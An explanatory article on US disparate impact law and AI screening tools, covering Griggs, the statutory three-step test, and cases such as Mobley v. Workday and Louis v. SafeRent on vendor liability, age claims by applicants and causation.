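# Can Existing Anti-Discrimination Law Reach Statistical Disparities Caused by AI Systems?

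## What disparate impact means and why trained models raise the question

Disparate impact is a doctrine of American anti-discrimination law under which a rule that is neutral on its face can be unlawful because it does unjustified or avoidable harm to a protected group, without proof that anyone intended the harm. A protected group consists of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, that a statute forbids using against them. The Supreme Court first recognised the doctrine in 1971, in a case about a diploma requirement and two aptitude tests at a power station. Employers, landlords and lenders now use machine-learning models for much of their screening, and it is an open question how well a doctrine developed for diplomas and paper tests fits these models.

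Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications and uses a model to score each one between 0 and 1. Applicants who score 0.5 or more go on to a recruiter, and the rest are rejected. Of the 6,000 applicants from group A, 3,000 pass; of the 4,000 from group B, 1,400 pass. The employer can explain each of the 2,600 rejections in group B by pointing to the score. An applicant who scored 0.46, for example, fell below the cut-off, and an applicant from group A with the same score would also have been rejected. But the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass, is 50% for A and 35% for B. At A's rate, 600 more applicants from B would have reached a recruiter, though nobody can identify which ones.

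A policy-level disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups that appears only across many decisions of one system, not in any single decision. Individual complaints are poorly suited to challenging it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that a candidate contests her own rejection, while group statistics cannot show her which decisions or factors produced the gap.

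### How a model produces a gap nobody intended

Real screening systems look much like the imagined one. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of pymetrics, which built screening models for employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and the games did not overtly record race or sex. The researchers counted a score below 0.5 as a rejection, because a position drew 2,404 applications on average and recruiters could not read them all.

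Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in 10.62% of positions, there was a statistically significant gap in which Black applicants' selection rate fell below 80% of the highest group's, the threshold below which a federal rule of thumb treats a gap as evidence of adverse impact. More than a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. An overall total can therefore hide a disparity, just as a single rejection can. The figures cover only the roughly 40% of applicants who reported their race, and the researchers expect them to understate the problem. The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it built.

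A model can produce disparities that nobody intended, partly because of its training examples. Developers train a model on past cases, each labeled with the outcome it should predict, and those labels often come from earlier human decisions. Barocas and Selbst (2016) warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that data mining can pass on the prejudices of earlier decision-makers. For each client, pymetrics used the gameplay of at least 50 current employees as its examples of success and random profiles from its database as the contrast. A high score therefore meant that an applicant played like those employees. If an employer's staff came mostly from one group, any habit of play common in that group could raise an applicant's score, even if it had nothing to do with the work.

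Leaving race out of the data does little if other facts carry the same information. Cofone therefore argues in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that blocking protected categories will rarely protect anyone. Prince and Schwarcz argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that if a characteristic predicts the outcome, a model trained without its obvious proxies will use less obvious ones.

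Applying one cut-off to everyone is equal treatment in the plainest sense, but it can also turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in outcomes. Suppose scores in groups A and B follow bell curves of the same width, with B's average half a standard deviation below A's. A cut-off at A's average passes 50% of A and about 31% of B, a ratio of 0.62. If an employer with few vacancies raises the cut-off by one standard deviation, the pass rates drop to about 16% and 7%, and the ratio falls to 0.42, although nobody's score has changed.

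Barocas and Selbst's list of mechanisms, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) summarises it, also includes how developers define the outcome they want to predict, collect the data and select features. One cannot always predict which group a model will favour. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), language models choosing between equally qualified candidates picked women more often than men. For software engineering jobs, they picked white candidates more often than Black ones when they could choose neither, but not when they had to choose, so an employer could change a racial disparity through a setting it regarded as a technical detail.

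### Why claims of intent rarely fit

Disparate treatment, the older and more familiar theory of discrimination in American law, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains that a plaintiff has to show that the decision-maker discriminated intentionally or explicitly took the characteristic into account. The imagined employer did neither. It bought a model to save time, the model had no field for group membership, and every applicant faced the same cut-off. Scholars have worried for a decade that such facts would make algorithms largely immune from disparate treatment claims.

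AI systems can also be involved in intentional discrimination. An employer can pick a model because of whom it excludes, and a developer can use a protected characteristic as an input. Either would be disparate treatment, but it is hard for outsiders to detect. Anyone with access to a model can change one input and see whether the score changes, but rejected applicants do not have that access. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, argues that opacity makes it impossible to detect whether a model uses protected characteristics, which is too strong as a general claim but true for those applicants. A disparate impact claim starts from outcomes, which outsiders have at least some chance of seeing. The early litigation has followed this line. Manasturean's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* reports that in *Mobley v.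 Workday*, a suit against a supplier of hiring software, the judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and let the disparate impact claim go forward.

The two theories are also in tension. Cofone calls it a paradox that a decision-maker must ignore protected characteristics to avoid disparate treatment but consider them to avoid disparate impact. The employer in the example could close its gap by lowering the cut-off for group B. But federal employment law forbids employers to adjust scores, or use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the groups are defined by one of these characteristics, a model's user must meet any obligation under disparate impact law without using separate cut-offs.

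### The case of the diploma and the two tests

The disparate impact doctrine comes from a dispute at a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, where Duke Power employed 95 people, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965, the company openly restricted Black employees to its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four other departments. Since 1955, it had required a high school diploma for new hires in every department except Labor. When it ended the open restriction, it began requiring a diploma for transfers out of Labor too. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (the federal statute against employment discrimination) took effect, it began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests as well as have a diploma. A few months later, it let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed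 two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension.

Duke Power said it adopted the diploma rule because its business was becoming more complex and some employees could not keep up, according to the appeals court's opinion (published on Justia). The court found no discriminatory purpose in the diploma rule or the tests, so it held that both were lawful.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court did not disturb the finding about purpose, but it reversed the result. It held that Title VII covers "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". A requirement that shuts out a protected group and has no demonstrable relation to the job is unlawful even if the employer meant well. Duke Power could not show such a relation. It had adopted both requirements without meaningfully studying whether they predicted performance, and white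 employees who had never met them still performed well and won promotion. The Court also said that Congress had not guaranteed anyone a job regardless of qualifications, and had ordered the removal only of "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".

The statistics were thin by later standards, and none described Duke Power's own workforce. A footnote in the opinion (reproduced in FindLaw, 2024) cites the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, against 12% of Black men. It also cites a separate case in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, found that 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black ones passed a battery that included the same two tests Duke Power used.

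The requirements in *Griggs* worked much like a screening model. A diploma in 1960s North Carolina was an input correlated with race, because the state had given Black children inferior schooling, and the company set one pass mark for everyone on its tests, near the national median for high school graduates. But *Griggs* was an easy case in two respects. Any worker at the station could name the two requirements that held him back, whereas an applicant rejected by a model may face thousands of inputs and know none of them. Duke Power also had no evidence that its tests predicted anything. The user of a trained model will nearly always have some, because training finds a statistical relation between the inputs and a chosen outcome.

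### The three-step test

For eighteen years courts worked out the details of disparate impact law from *Griggs* and the cases that followed. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a suit by nonwhite workers at Alaskan salmon canneries, and by five votes to four it made disparate impact claims harder to win. The most contested part of the ruling concerned the employer's justification. In *Griggs*, the Court had given employers the burden of showing that a requirement was related to the job. The majority in *Wards Cove* said that this was only a burden of production, meaning that the employer had to offer some evidence of a business reason. The workers kept the burden of persuasion, which decides who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The majority also lowered the standard for the justification, so that a practice had to serve legitimate employment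 goals "in a significant way" but did not have to be essential.

Congress responded to *Wards Cove* with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Congress declared that the decision had weakened federal civil rights protections, and one stated purpose of the Act was to codify the concepts of "business necessity" and "job related" from *Griggs* and the other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Disparate impact had rested on the Court's reading of Title VII until the Act wrote it into the statute, at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k). The EEOC's text of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964) gives the test in three steps.

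1. **The plaintiff** must point to a particular practice of the employer's and demonstrate that it causes a disparate impact on a group defined by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This first showing is the prima facie case.
2. **The employer** must then demonstrate that the practice is job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. If it fails, the plaintiff wins.
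3. **The plaintiff** can still win if the employer succeeds, by demonstrating that an alternative practice exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative: one that serves the employer's purpose as well, or nearly as well, with a smaller disparity.

The word "demonstrate" settles the dispute over the burden of proof at the second step. The employer now has to persuade the court as well as produce evidence, so it loses if two experts disagree about whether a hiring model predicts anything relevant and the judge cannot decide between them.

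Congress did not undo all of *Wards Cove*. Plaintiffs must still tie the disparity to a particular practice, unless a court cannot separate the elements of the decision process for analysis. Congress did not define alternative practices, but referred courts to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision. It also left "job related" and "business necessity" undefined, and much of the present argument is about how demanding those terms are. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the same three steps but treats the employer's burden as light, and contends that the doctrine as the EEOC has long applied it is unconstitutional.

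For someone rejected by the imagined employer's model, the test turns into a series of questions, and a wrong answer to an early one can end the case before the later ones arise:

1. Does a statute that recognises disparate impact cover this kind of decision, and does it cover the deployer that used the model, the vendor that built it, or both?
2. Which practice caused the gap: the model as a whole, one of its inputs, or the cut-off?
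3. Is the gap large enough, and unlikely enough to be chance, among the right set of applicants?
4. Can the defendant justify the practice, and is it enough that the model predicts something accurately?
5. Could the defendant have used another model or procedure that served its purpose with a smaller gap?

The employer or its vendor holds the scores, the training data and the applicants' records, so at almost every stage the plaintiff also has to work out how to get them.

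## Which decisions and which companies the statutes cover

The United States has no general statute against disparate impact. Congress legislated one field at a time, and each law has its own list of decisions and protected groups. Whether a rejected person can sue over an unintended disparity therefore depends first on what the AI system was deciding. These are the federal statutes that matter most:

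| Statute | Decisions covered | Protected groups | Is disparate impact available? | Can private people sue over it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (1964) | Hiring, firing, pay and promotion at employers with 15 or more employees | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Yes, in the text since 1991 | Yes |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA, 1967) | The same, at employers with 20 or more employees | People aged 40 or over | Yes for employees; courts disagree about job applicants | Yes, with the same dispute |
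| Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA, 1990), employment provisions | The same, at employers with 15 or more employees | People with disabilities | Yes, in the text | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Sale, rental, financing and advertising of housing | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, families with children | Yes, by a 2015 Supreme Court decision | Yes |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Any aspect of a credit transaction | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance | Disputed; the Supreme Court has never decided | Yes, if the court accepts the theory |
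| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act (1964) | Programmes that receive federal money | Race, colour, national origin | Only through agency regulations | No, since 2001 |
| Section 1981 (from the Civil Rights Act of 1866) | Making and enforcing contracts of any kind | Race, including ancestry | No | No; private suits need proof of intent |

The three employment statutes leave out the smallest employers and do not protect independent contractors, so a self-employed driver has no claim under them when a platform's software cuts off his work. The age statute is weaker than the others because an employer can defend a disparity by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity. The ADA is more favorable to plaintiffs. It forbids selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability" unless the employer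 can justify them, so one person can sue over her own rejection without group statistics. That helps because disabilities vary so much that a hiring model can reject people with one condition and barely change the overall numbers.

The Supreme Court held by five votes to four in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, although it set strict conditions on proving causation. A Dallas non-profit had argued that the way Texas distributed tax credits for low-income housing kept that housing in mostly Black neighbourhoods. The Court relied partly on the Act's ban on making housing "otherwise unavailable", a phrase about consequences. The Act also covers companies other than landlords. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*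 (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) describes the Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over the algorithms that decided which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Act, and had to stop using protected characteristics to target those advertisements.

Borrowers have less statutory support for disparate-impact claims. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination against a credit applicant "on the basis of" a protected characteristic, but it has no phrase like the Fair Housing Act's "otherwise unavailable". For decades regulators read it to include disparate impact, and most lower courts that considered the question accepted or assumed that reading. But the reasoning of *Inclusive Communities* relies heavily on wording that the credit statute lacks, and federal agencies have since turned against the doctrine in both housing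 and credit.

Title VI covers nearly all universities, police departments and state benefit offices, because they take federal money. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English, which she said had a disparate impact on people of foreign origin. The Supreme Court took it as settled that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination. Agencies had issued regulations under the statute that prohibited disparate impact, but the Court held, five to four, that private people could not sue to enforce them. That left enforcement to the agencies, and in December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate impact provisions of its own Title VI regulations (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). An applicant rejected by a university's admissions model would therefore need evidence of intentional discrimination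 to sue under Title VI.

Section 1981 has the widest reach of all, since almost any purchase is a contract, but it too requires intent.

### Decisions outside every disparate impact statute

Many of the decisions AI systems make about people fall outside these laws. Suppose a ride-hailing company's pricing model charges more for trips to mostly Black neighbourhoods. The trip is not a job, a home or a loan, so these laws don't apply. Section 1981 covers the contract between rider and company, but the rider must prove that the company meant to discriminate. Title II of the 1964 Act covers hotels, restaurants and theatres, but not most ordinary shops, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it allows disparate impact claims.

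Whether a federal anti-discrimination statute covers an insurer's decision can depend on what the policy insures. In one of the 15 legal actions that Chien and colleagues collected, homeowners in the Midwest allege that State Farm's software predicted more fraud from Black policyholders and so put their claims under greater scrutiny. The homeowners can present this as a housing case because the policies insure homes. A driver with the same complaint about a car insurer has no equivalent federal statute.

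Policing is even harder to challenge under these statutes. A resident whose street gets extra patrols because of a predictive model can invoke Title VI if the police department takes federal money, but *Sandoval* bars the resident from suing over disparate impact. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection does not help either, because the Supreme Court has required proof of a discriminatory purpose since *Washington v. Davis* (1976).

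The Federal Trade Commission worked around the gap in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid by using its power over unfair business practices. The Commission alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as shoplifters, and that false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers. The case ended in a settlement. Shoppers cannot sue under the law that grants this power, and whether the Commission uses it depends on the agency's leadership.

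General-purpose chatbots are perhaps the clearest gap in coverage. A chatbot might give worse medical advice to people who write in African American English, but its developer is not employing, housing or lending to them, and none of the disparate impact statutes lists poor advice as a covered decision. If an employer used the same chatbot to rank CVs, Title VII would apply to the ranking. Because coverage depends on how someone uses the model, a plaintiff has little basis for challenging a chatbot's general use.

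### Mobley v. Workday and the liability of vendors

A statute that covers a decision may not cover the company that built the model used to make it. Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA regulate employers and employment agencies, and a software vendor looks like neither. In the leading case, *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in February 2023, Derek Mobley sued the vendor but none of the companies that had turned him down.

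The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) gives the facts as Mobley alleges them. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He holds a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform, and every application failed. One was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

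Many of the positions also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he says people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on them. His complaint alleged that the tools incorporated "pymetrics", the name of the firm whose game-based models Bommasani and colleagues studied.

Suing the vendor made practical sense because a person who applies once to each of a hundred employers has only one rejection from each to use as evidence. Workday was common to all the rejections. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that a hundred rejections through one platform resembled a single employer rejecting a hundred qualified applicants like Mobley. She found this enough, with his other allegations, to plead a disparity. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they make a plausible claim. The same evidence would be weak at trial, since Mobley's applications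 also shared his CV, which could explain the rejections.

The first version of the complaint had failed even that test, and Judge Lin dismissed it in January 2024 with permission to amend. Mobley had argued that Workday was an employment agency, but according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), he did not say whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture. His amended complaint kept the employment agency theory and added that Workday was the employers' agent.

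In July 2024 Judge Lin rejected the employment agency theory for good. The statutes define an employment agency as one that regularly undertakes "to procure employees for an employer", and she read "procure" to mean finding candidates, which is a different service from screening people who have already applied. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and encountered Workday's software only after he clicked through to apply.

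The agent theory succeeded, in four steps:

1. Each of the three statutes defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. Federal appeals courts elsewhere had held that a third party becomes such an agent when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. In *Spirt*, a 1982 case, the Second Circuit applied this to an outside benefits administrator whose mortality tables gave women smaller pensions.
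3. Deciding whom to reject is such a function, since "refuse to hire" is among the first things Title VII forbids.
4. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated it. Workday advertised that its software could move candidates forward or reject them automatically, and rejections in the middle of the night suggested that no recruiter had read the application.

It made no difference to the judge that software did the rejecting. If that mattered, she reasoned, the pension administrator in *Spirt* could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that paid women less.

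Workday answered that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Judge Lin's, had ruled out separate liability for agents in *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993). Workday first raised this argument at the hearing, so Judge Lin held that it had waived the point, but she addressed it anyway. *Miller* protected individual supervisors because they have limited means and their employer already has good reason to control them. Workday has ample means, and its customers do not closely control its tools.

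She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sold it to unsuspecting employers. The lawyer conceded that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would require the employer to know. Unless the vendor could be held liable as an agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable for the deliberate discrimination.

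Under the ruling, a software vendor becomes an agent when its product helps decide which applicants advance, so not every software company is exposed to liability. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet has taken no part in the decision. Neither has the provider of the email service that sends the rejections.

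Many products are close to that line. A tool may rank candidates and leave the decision to a recruiter, and Workday describes its products in roughly those terms, with "a focus on human decision-making" (quoted in HR Dive, 2026). Chang proposes treating the vendor as in effect rejecting people if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, but not if they treat the score as one consideration among several. This test is sensible, but plaintiffs will struggle to apply it without records of how often recruiters disagreed with the software.

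Chang also says the theory does not cover the publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, when an employer runs the model itself. The publisher has no arrangement with the employer, so the employer has not delegated anything to it. The employer would then be the only defendant.

The agent theory is weakest on control. Under the common law of agency, an agent acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control, but an employer that buys a proprietary model cannot see how it works or direct it. Chang replies that the right to control is enough even if the employer never uses it, and that customers keep this right because they can reconfigure features, override results, audit the outputs or cancel the contract. But nearly every business customer can cancel a contract, so if that counts as control, the requirement excludes hardly any vendors and the argument depends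 entirely on the delegation of a hiring function. The ruling is also in some tension with the control requirement, because Judge Lin distinguished *Miller* partly on the ground that Workday's customers did *not* tightly control its tools. An appeals court that applied the common-law definition strictly could use that passage against Mobley.

The theory has firmer support than the guidance the EEOC withdrew in January 2025. It comes from the words "any agent" in the statutes, and Chang points out that the Supreme Court usually gives an undefined legal term its common-law meaning. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024, but the ruling does not depend on it.

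By June 2026 the case had grown to four named plaintiffs. Mobley's own surviving claims are for disparate impact by race under Title VII, by disability under the ADA and by age under the ADEA (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). One of the new plaintiffs, a cancer survivor with asthma, lost her disability claim in March because she had not explained how the software could disadvantage her. She then alleged that it could infer illness from medical leave and other patterns in a work history, and Judge Lin let the amended claim proceed. Workday denies discriminating and says its recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. No court has yet decided whether the tools produce a disparity or whether Workday's customers delegate decisions to them.

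### Louis v. SafeRent and tenant screening

A plaintiff can pursue a vendor more directly under the Fair Housing Act than under Title VII. Title VII lists the kinds of organisation it regulates, but the central provision of the Fair Housing Act prohibits acts such as making a dwelling unavailable because of race, without specifying who must commit them. A plaintiff can therefore argue that a screening company itself made the home unavailable, without proving that it was the landlord's agent.

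SafeRent Solutions sold landlords a score meant to predict how an applicant would perform as a tenant. The score drew on eviction records and credit history, including debts unrelated to rent. It did not factor in housing vouchers, a federal subsidy that a public housing authority pays directly to the landlord. When a tenant has a voucher, a poor credit record is much less useful for predicting whether the rent will be paid, because the housing authority pays most of it.

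Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in 2021 and offered references showing that she had paid her rent on time for more than fifteen years. SafeRent gave her a score of 324 and advised the landlord to decline her, which the landlord did. She and another Black voucher holder, Monica Douglas, sued in 2022. Federal law does not protect voucher holders as a group, so the federal claim had to be based on race. The plaintiffs alleged that Black and Hispanic renters were more likely to have low credit scores and to use vouchers, and that SafeRent's score therefore had a disparate impact on them.

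SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions and that the Act did not apply to a company that only supplied scores. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley of the federal district court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the fair housing claim against it. It was enough that the plaintiffs had alleged that SafeRent designed the score and kept its workings from landlords, who relied on its recommendations. The reasoning is close to Judge Lin's a year later, that a company that in practice makes the decision cannot avoid the statute just because someone else formally issues the rejection.

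The parties settled for about $2.275 million, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. For five years, it may not show landlords nationwide a score or a recommendation to accept or decline applicants who use vouchers, unless an independent body has validated the score for voucher users. Landlords can still see the underlying records but must evaluate those themselves. The terms go further than many court orders would, but the settlement binds only its parties, and other courts don't have to follow Judge Kelley's ruling.

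A vendor of credit models is harder to hold liable. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act regulates "creditors", which its implementing regulation defines as businesses that regularly take part in credit decisions. A company that sells a scoring model to a bank can argue that it takes part in none. A plaintiff could respond with the reasoning of *Mobley* and *SafeRent*, but the Act's wording supports that reasoning less than "any agent" in Title VII or "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act.

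### Whether job applicants can bring age claims

The largest part of *Mobley* concerns age. Judge Lin has provisionally allowed applicants aged forty or over to join a nationwide collective action. The entire action depends on a question about the statute's grammar, which two appeals courts have decided against job applicants.

The ADEA's disparate impact provision forbids an employer "to limit, segregate, or classify his employees" because of age in a way that deprives "any individual" of job opportunities or otherwise harms "his status as an employee." The words "his employees" and "status as an employee" suggest that the provision protects only people who already have a job, but "any individual" suggests that it protects anyone.

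In the 11th Circuit case *Richard M. Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company, et al* (2016), R.J. Reynolds had given recruiters a profile of the "targeted candidate" as someone two to three years out of college, according to the ABA Journal's *Older job applicants can't assert disparate impact in age-bias suits*. A three-judge panel found the provision ambiguous and deferred to the EEOC, which reads it to include applicants. The full court then reconsidered the case and ruled, by eight votes to three according to Hunton's *11th Circ.'s Stance On Disparate Impact For Job Applicants*, that a rejected applicant cannot sue under the provision because he has "no status as an employee".

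The Seventh Circuit followed in 2019. Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, applied for a job at CareFusion that called for at least three and no more than seven years of experience, and the company hired a 29-year-old (Justia, *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp*, 2019). The full court rejected his disparate impact claim by eight votes to four (HR Dive). Kleber relied on *Griggs*, which had interpreted the same words in Title VII. The majority replied that the workers in *Griggs* were already employees. It added that Congress amended Title VII the year after *Griggs* to include "applicants for employment" but never did the same for the ADEA (Axley, *7th Circuit*). Because of that amendment, applicants' race and sex claims under Title VII do not face the same objection.

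A trial judge in the Northern District of California had reached the opposite conclusion in 2017, in *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers*. AARP and AARP Foundation (2026), which advocate for older Americans and whose lawyers also worked on *Rabin* and *Kleber*, defended that decision in a brief supporting Mobley. They argue that "any individual" would add nothing if it meant only employees. They also cite *Robinson v. Shell Oil*, a unanimous 1997 Supreme Court decision which held that "employees" in another part of Title VII could include former employees.

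*Griggs* supports applicants more than the Seventh Circuit allowed, because Duke Power imposed its diploma and test requirements on both new hires and transfers, and the Supreme Court struck down the requirements without distinguishing between the two groups. But the provision refers to employees at its beginning and end, and "any individual" can be read to mean any employee. The text plausibly supports either reading, so a judge's view of the statute's purpose will probably decide the question. *Rabin* never reached an appeals court on this question because PricewaterhouseCoopers settled for nearly $12 million in 2021, as Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026) notes.

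In January 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to abandon *Rabin*. It relied on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court ended a forty-year practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Workday argued that *Rabin* rested on deference to the EEOC and so was no longer good law. It also argued that Congress had considered bills to cover applicants expressly but had not passed them, which implied that the existing law did not cover applicants.

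On 6 March she ruled against Workday on both points. She wrote that *Rabin* rested on the court's own reading of the text, not on deference, and that *Loper Bright* still lets courts give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive. She found the EEOC's long-held view persuasive. She also noted that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments based on failed bills. In the commentary *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the lawyer Bussing calls Workday's arguments "sketchy". That is fair to the argument about failed bills, but Workday's reading of the statute is serious, since 16 of the 23 judges who voted on it in the two full appeals courts accepted it.

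Workday then asked for permission to appeal before the rest of the case was decided. Judge Lin refused on 6 July 2026, according to the chronology in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. With evidence-gathering under way and an amended complaint on file, an appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation" (quoted in Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). For now, an older applicant in Chicago or Atlanta can join a claim in San Francisco that a federal court in her own city would have to dismiss. The Ninth Circuit has yet to rule on the question, and if it sides with the other two circuits, the age collective will lose its legal basis, however strong the statistics are.

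## Tying the disparity to a specific practice

A plaintiff with the right statute and the right defendant must also identify a specific practice of the defendant's and prove that it causes the gap between groups. The gap alone is not enough, because an employer's workforce can be unbalanced as a result of who lives nearby, who hears about a vacancy or who applies.

The Supreme Court began to set out this requirement in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Clara Watson, a Black employee of a Texas bank, applied for four supervisory jobs, and each went to a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and left promotions to its supervisors' judgement. The Court held that disparate impact applies to such judgement as well as to diploma requirements and tests, since an employer could otherwise avoid the doctrine by adding an interview to its selection process. Four Justices added that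 a plaintiff must isolate and identify the specific practice responsible for a disparity, because they feared that employers would otherwise adopt quotas to avoid being sued over their statistics.

A majority adopted that requirement a year later in *Wards Cove*. The cannery workers had challenged several practices at once, including nepotism, a preference for rehiring past employees and separate hiring channels for different jobs. The Court said they had to show the effect of each one.

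In 1991 Congress kept the *Wards Cove* rule that a Title VII plaintiff must demonstrate that "each particular challenged employment practice" causes a disparate impact. It made an exception: if she can show that the elements of the decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the whole process as one practice. Suppose a manager weighs a CV, a test result and a reference together and records only yes or no. Nobody can tell afterwards what each item contributed, so the exception would apply. If the manager had first rejected everyone who scored below 60 on the test, the records would show the effect of that step, and the plaintiff would have to challenge it separately.

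The exception may not be available for the age claims in *Mobley*, where the plaintiffs need it most. Congress added it to Title VII but not to the age statute, and in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) the Supreme Court held that *Wards Cove* still governs age claims. The older police officers in that case lost because they had objected to a pay plan in general without identifying anything in it that disadvantaged them. If a court decides that Workday's features are separate practices, the wording of the age statute gives the plaintiffs no way to challenge them as one.

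### Robust causality in housing cases

*Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 housing decision, made causation a condition of every disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. The majority wrote that a claim based on statistics must fail unless the plaintiff can point to a policy of the defendant's that causes the disparity. It called this "a robust causality requirement" and said it would protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. The Dallas non-profit that brought the case won at the Supreme Court but lost under this test on remand in 2016. The trial judge ruled for Texas because the non-profit had challenged the state agency's use of discretion in general and had not identified a specific policy.

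Lower courts disagree about how much the word "robust" adds to the causation requirement. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a Virginia landlord required every adult tenant to prove lawful residence. The Fourth Circuit accepted that the rule caused a disparity because undocumented immigrants made up about 36% of the state's Latino population and under 4% of everyone else. A year later, the Fifth Circuit rejected a challenge to Dallas-area landlords who refused housing vouchers. Black households used vouchers far more often than white households, but the court required facts showing that the landlords' policy, rather than this existing pattern, had produced the racial imbalance.

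This disagreement matters a lot when the practice is a model. A tenant score built on credit history mostly passes on a disparity that already exists in credit records. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, the scoring company can argue that it did not create that disparity. The Fourth Circuit asked only whether the landlord's rule harmed one group more. The Fourth Circuit's approach is closer to *Griggs*, since Duke Power had not caused North Carolina's inferior schooling for Black children either. The company was liable because its job requirements shut out more Black workers as a result of that schooling.

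### A fair final result does not excuse a discriminatory step

An employer might concede that its model favours one group but argue that later stages of selection offset the disparity. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a state welfare department were provisional supervisors who had to pass a written test to keep their posts, and they failed it. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (80%). Connecticut then promoted Black candidates at a higher overall rate, choosing 11 of the 48 (23%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (14%).

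The Court held, five to four, that this "bottom line" was no defence. Title VII protects each person's chance to compete, and a test that had nothing to do with the job would still have shut out Teal, however many other Black candidates the state promoted. Justice Powell argued in dissent that because the plaintiffs could prove disparate impact only with group figures, the employer should be able to rebut it with figures for the same group.

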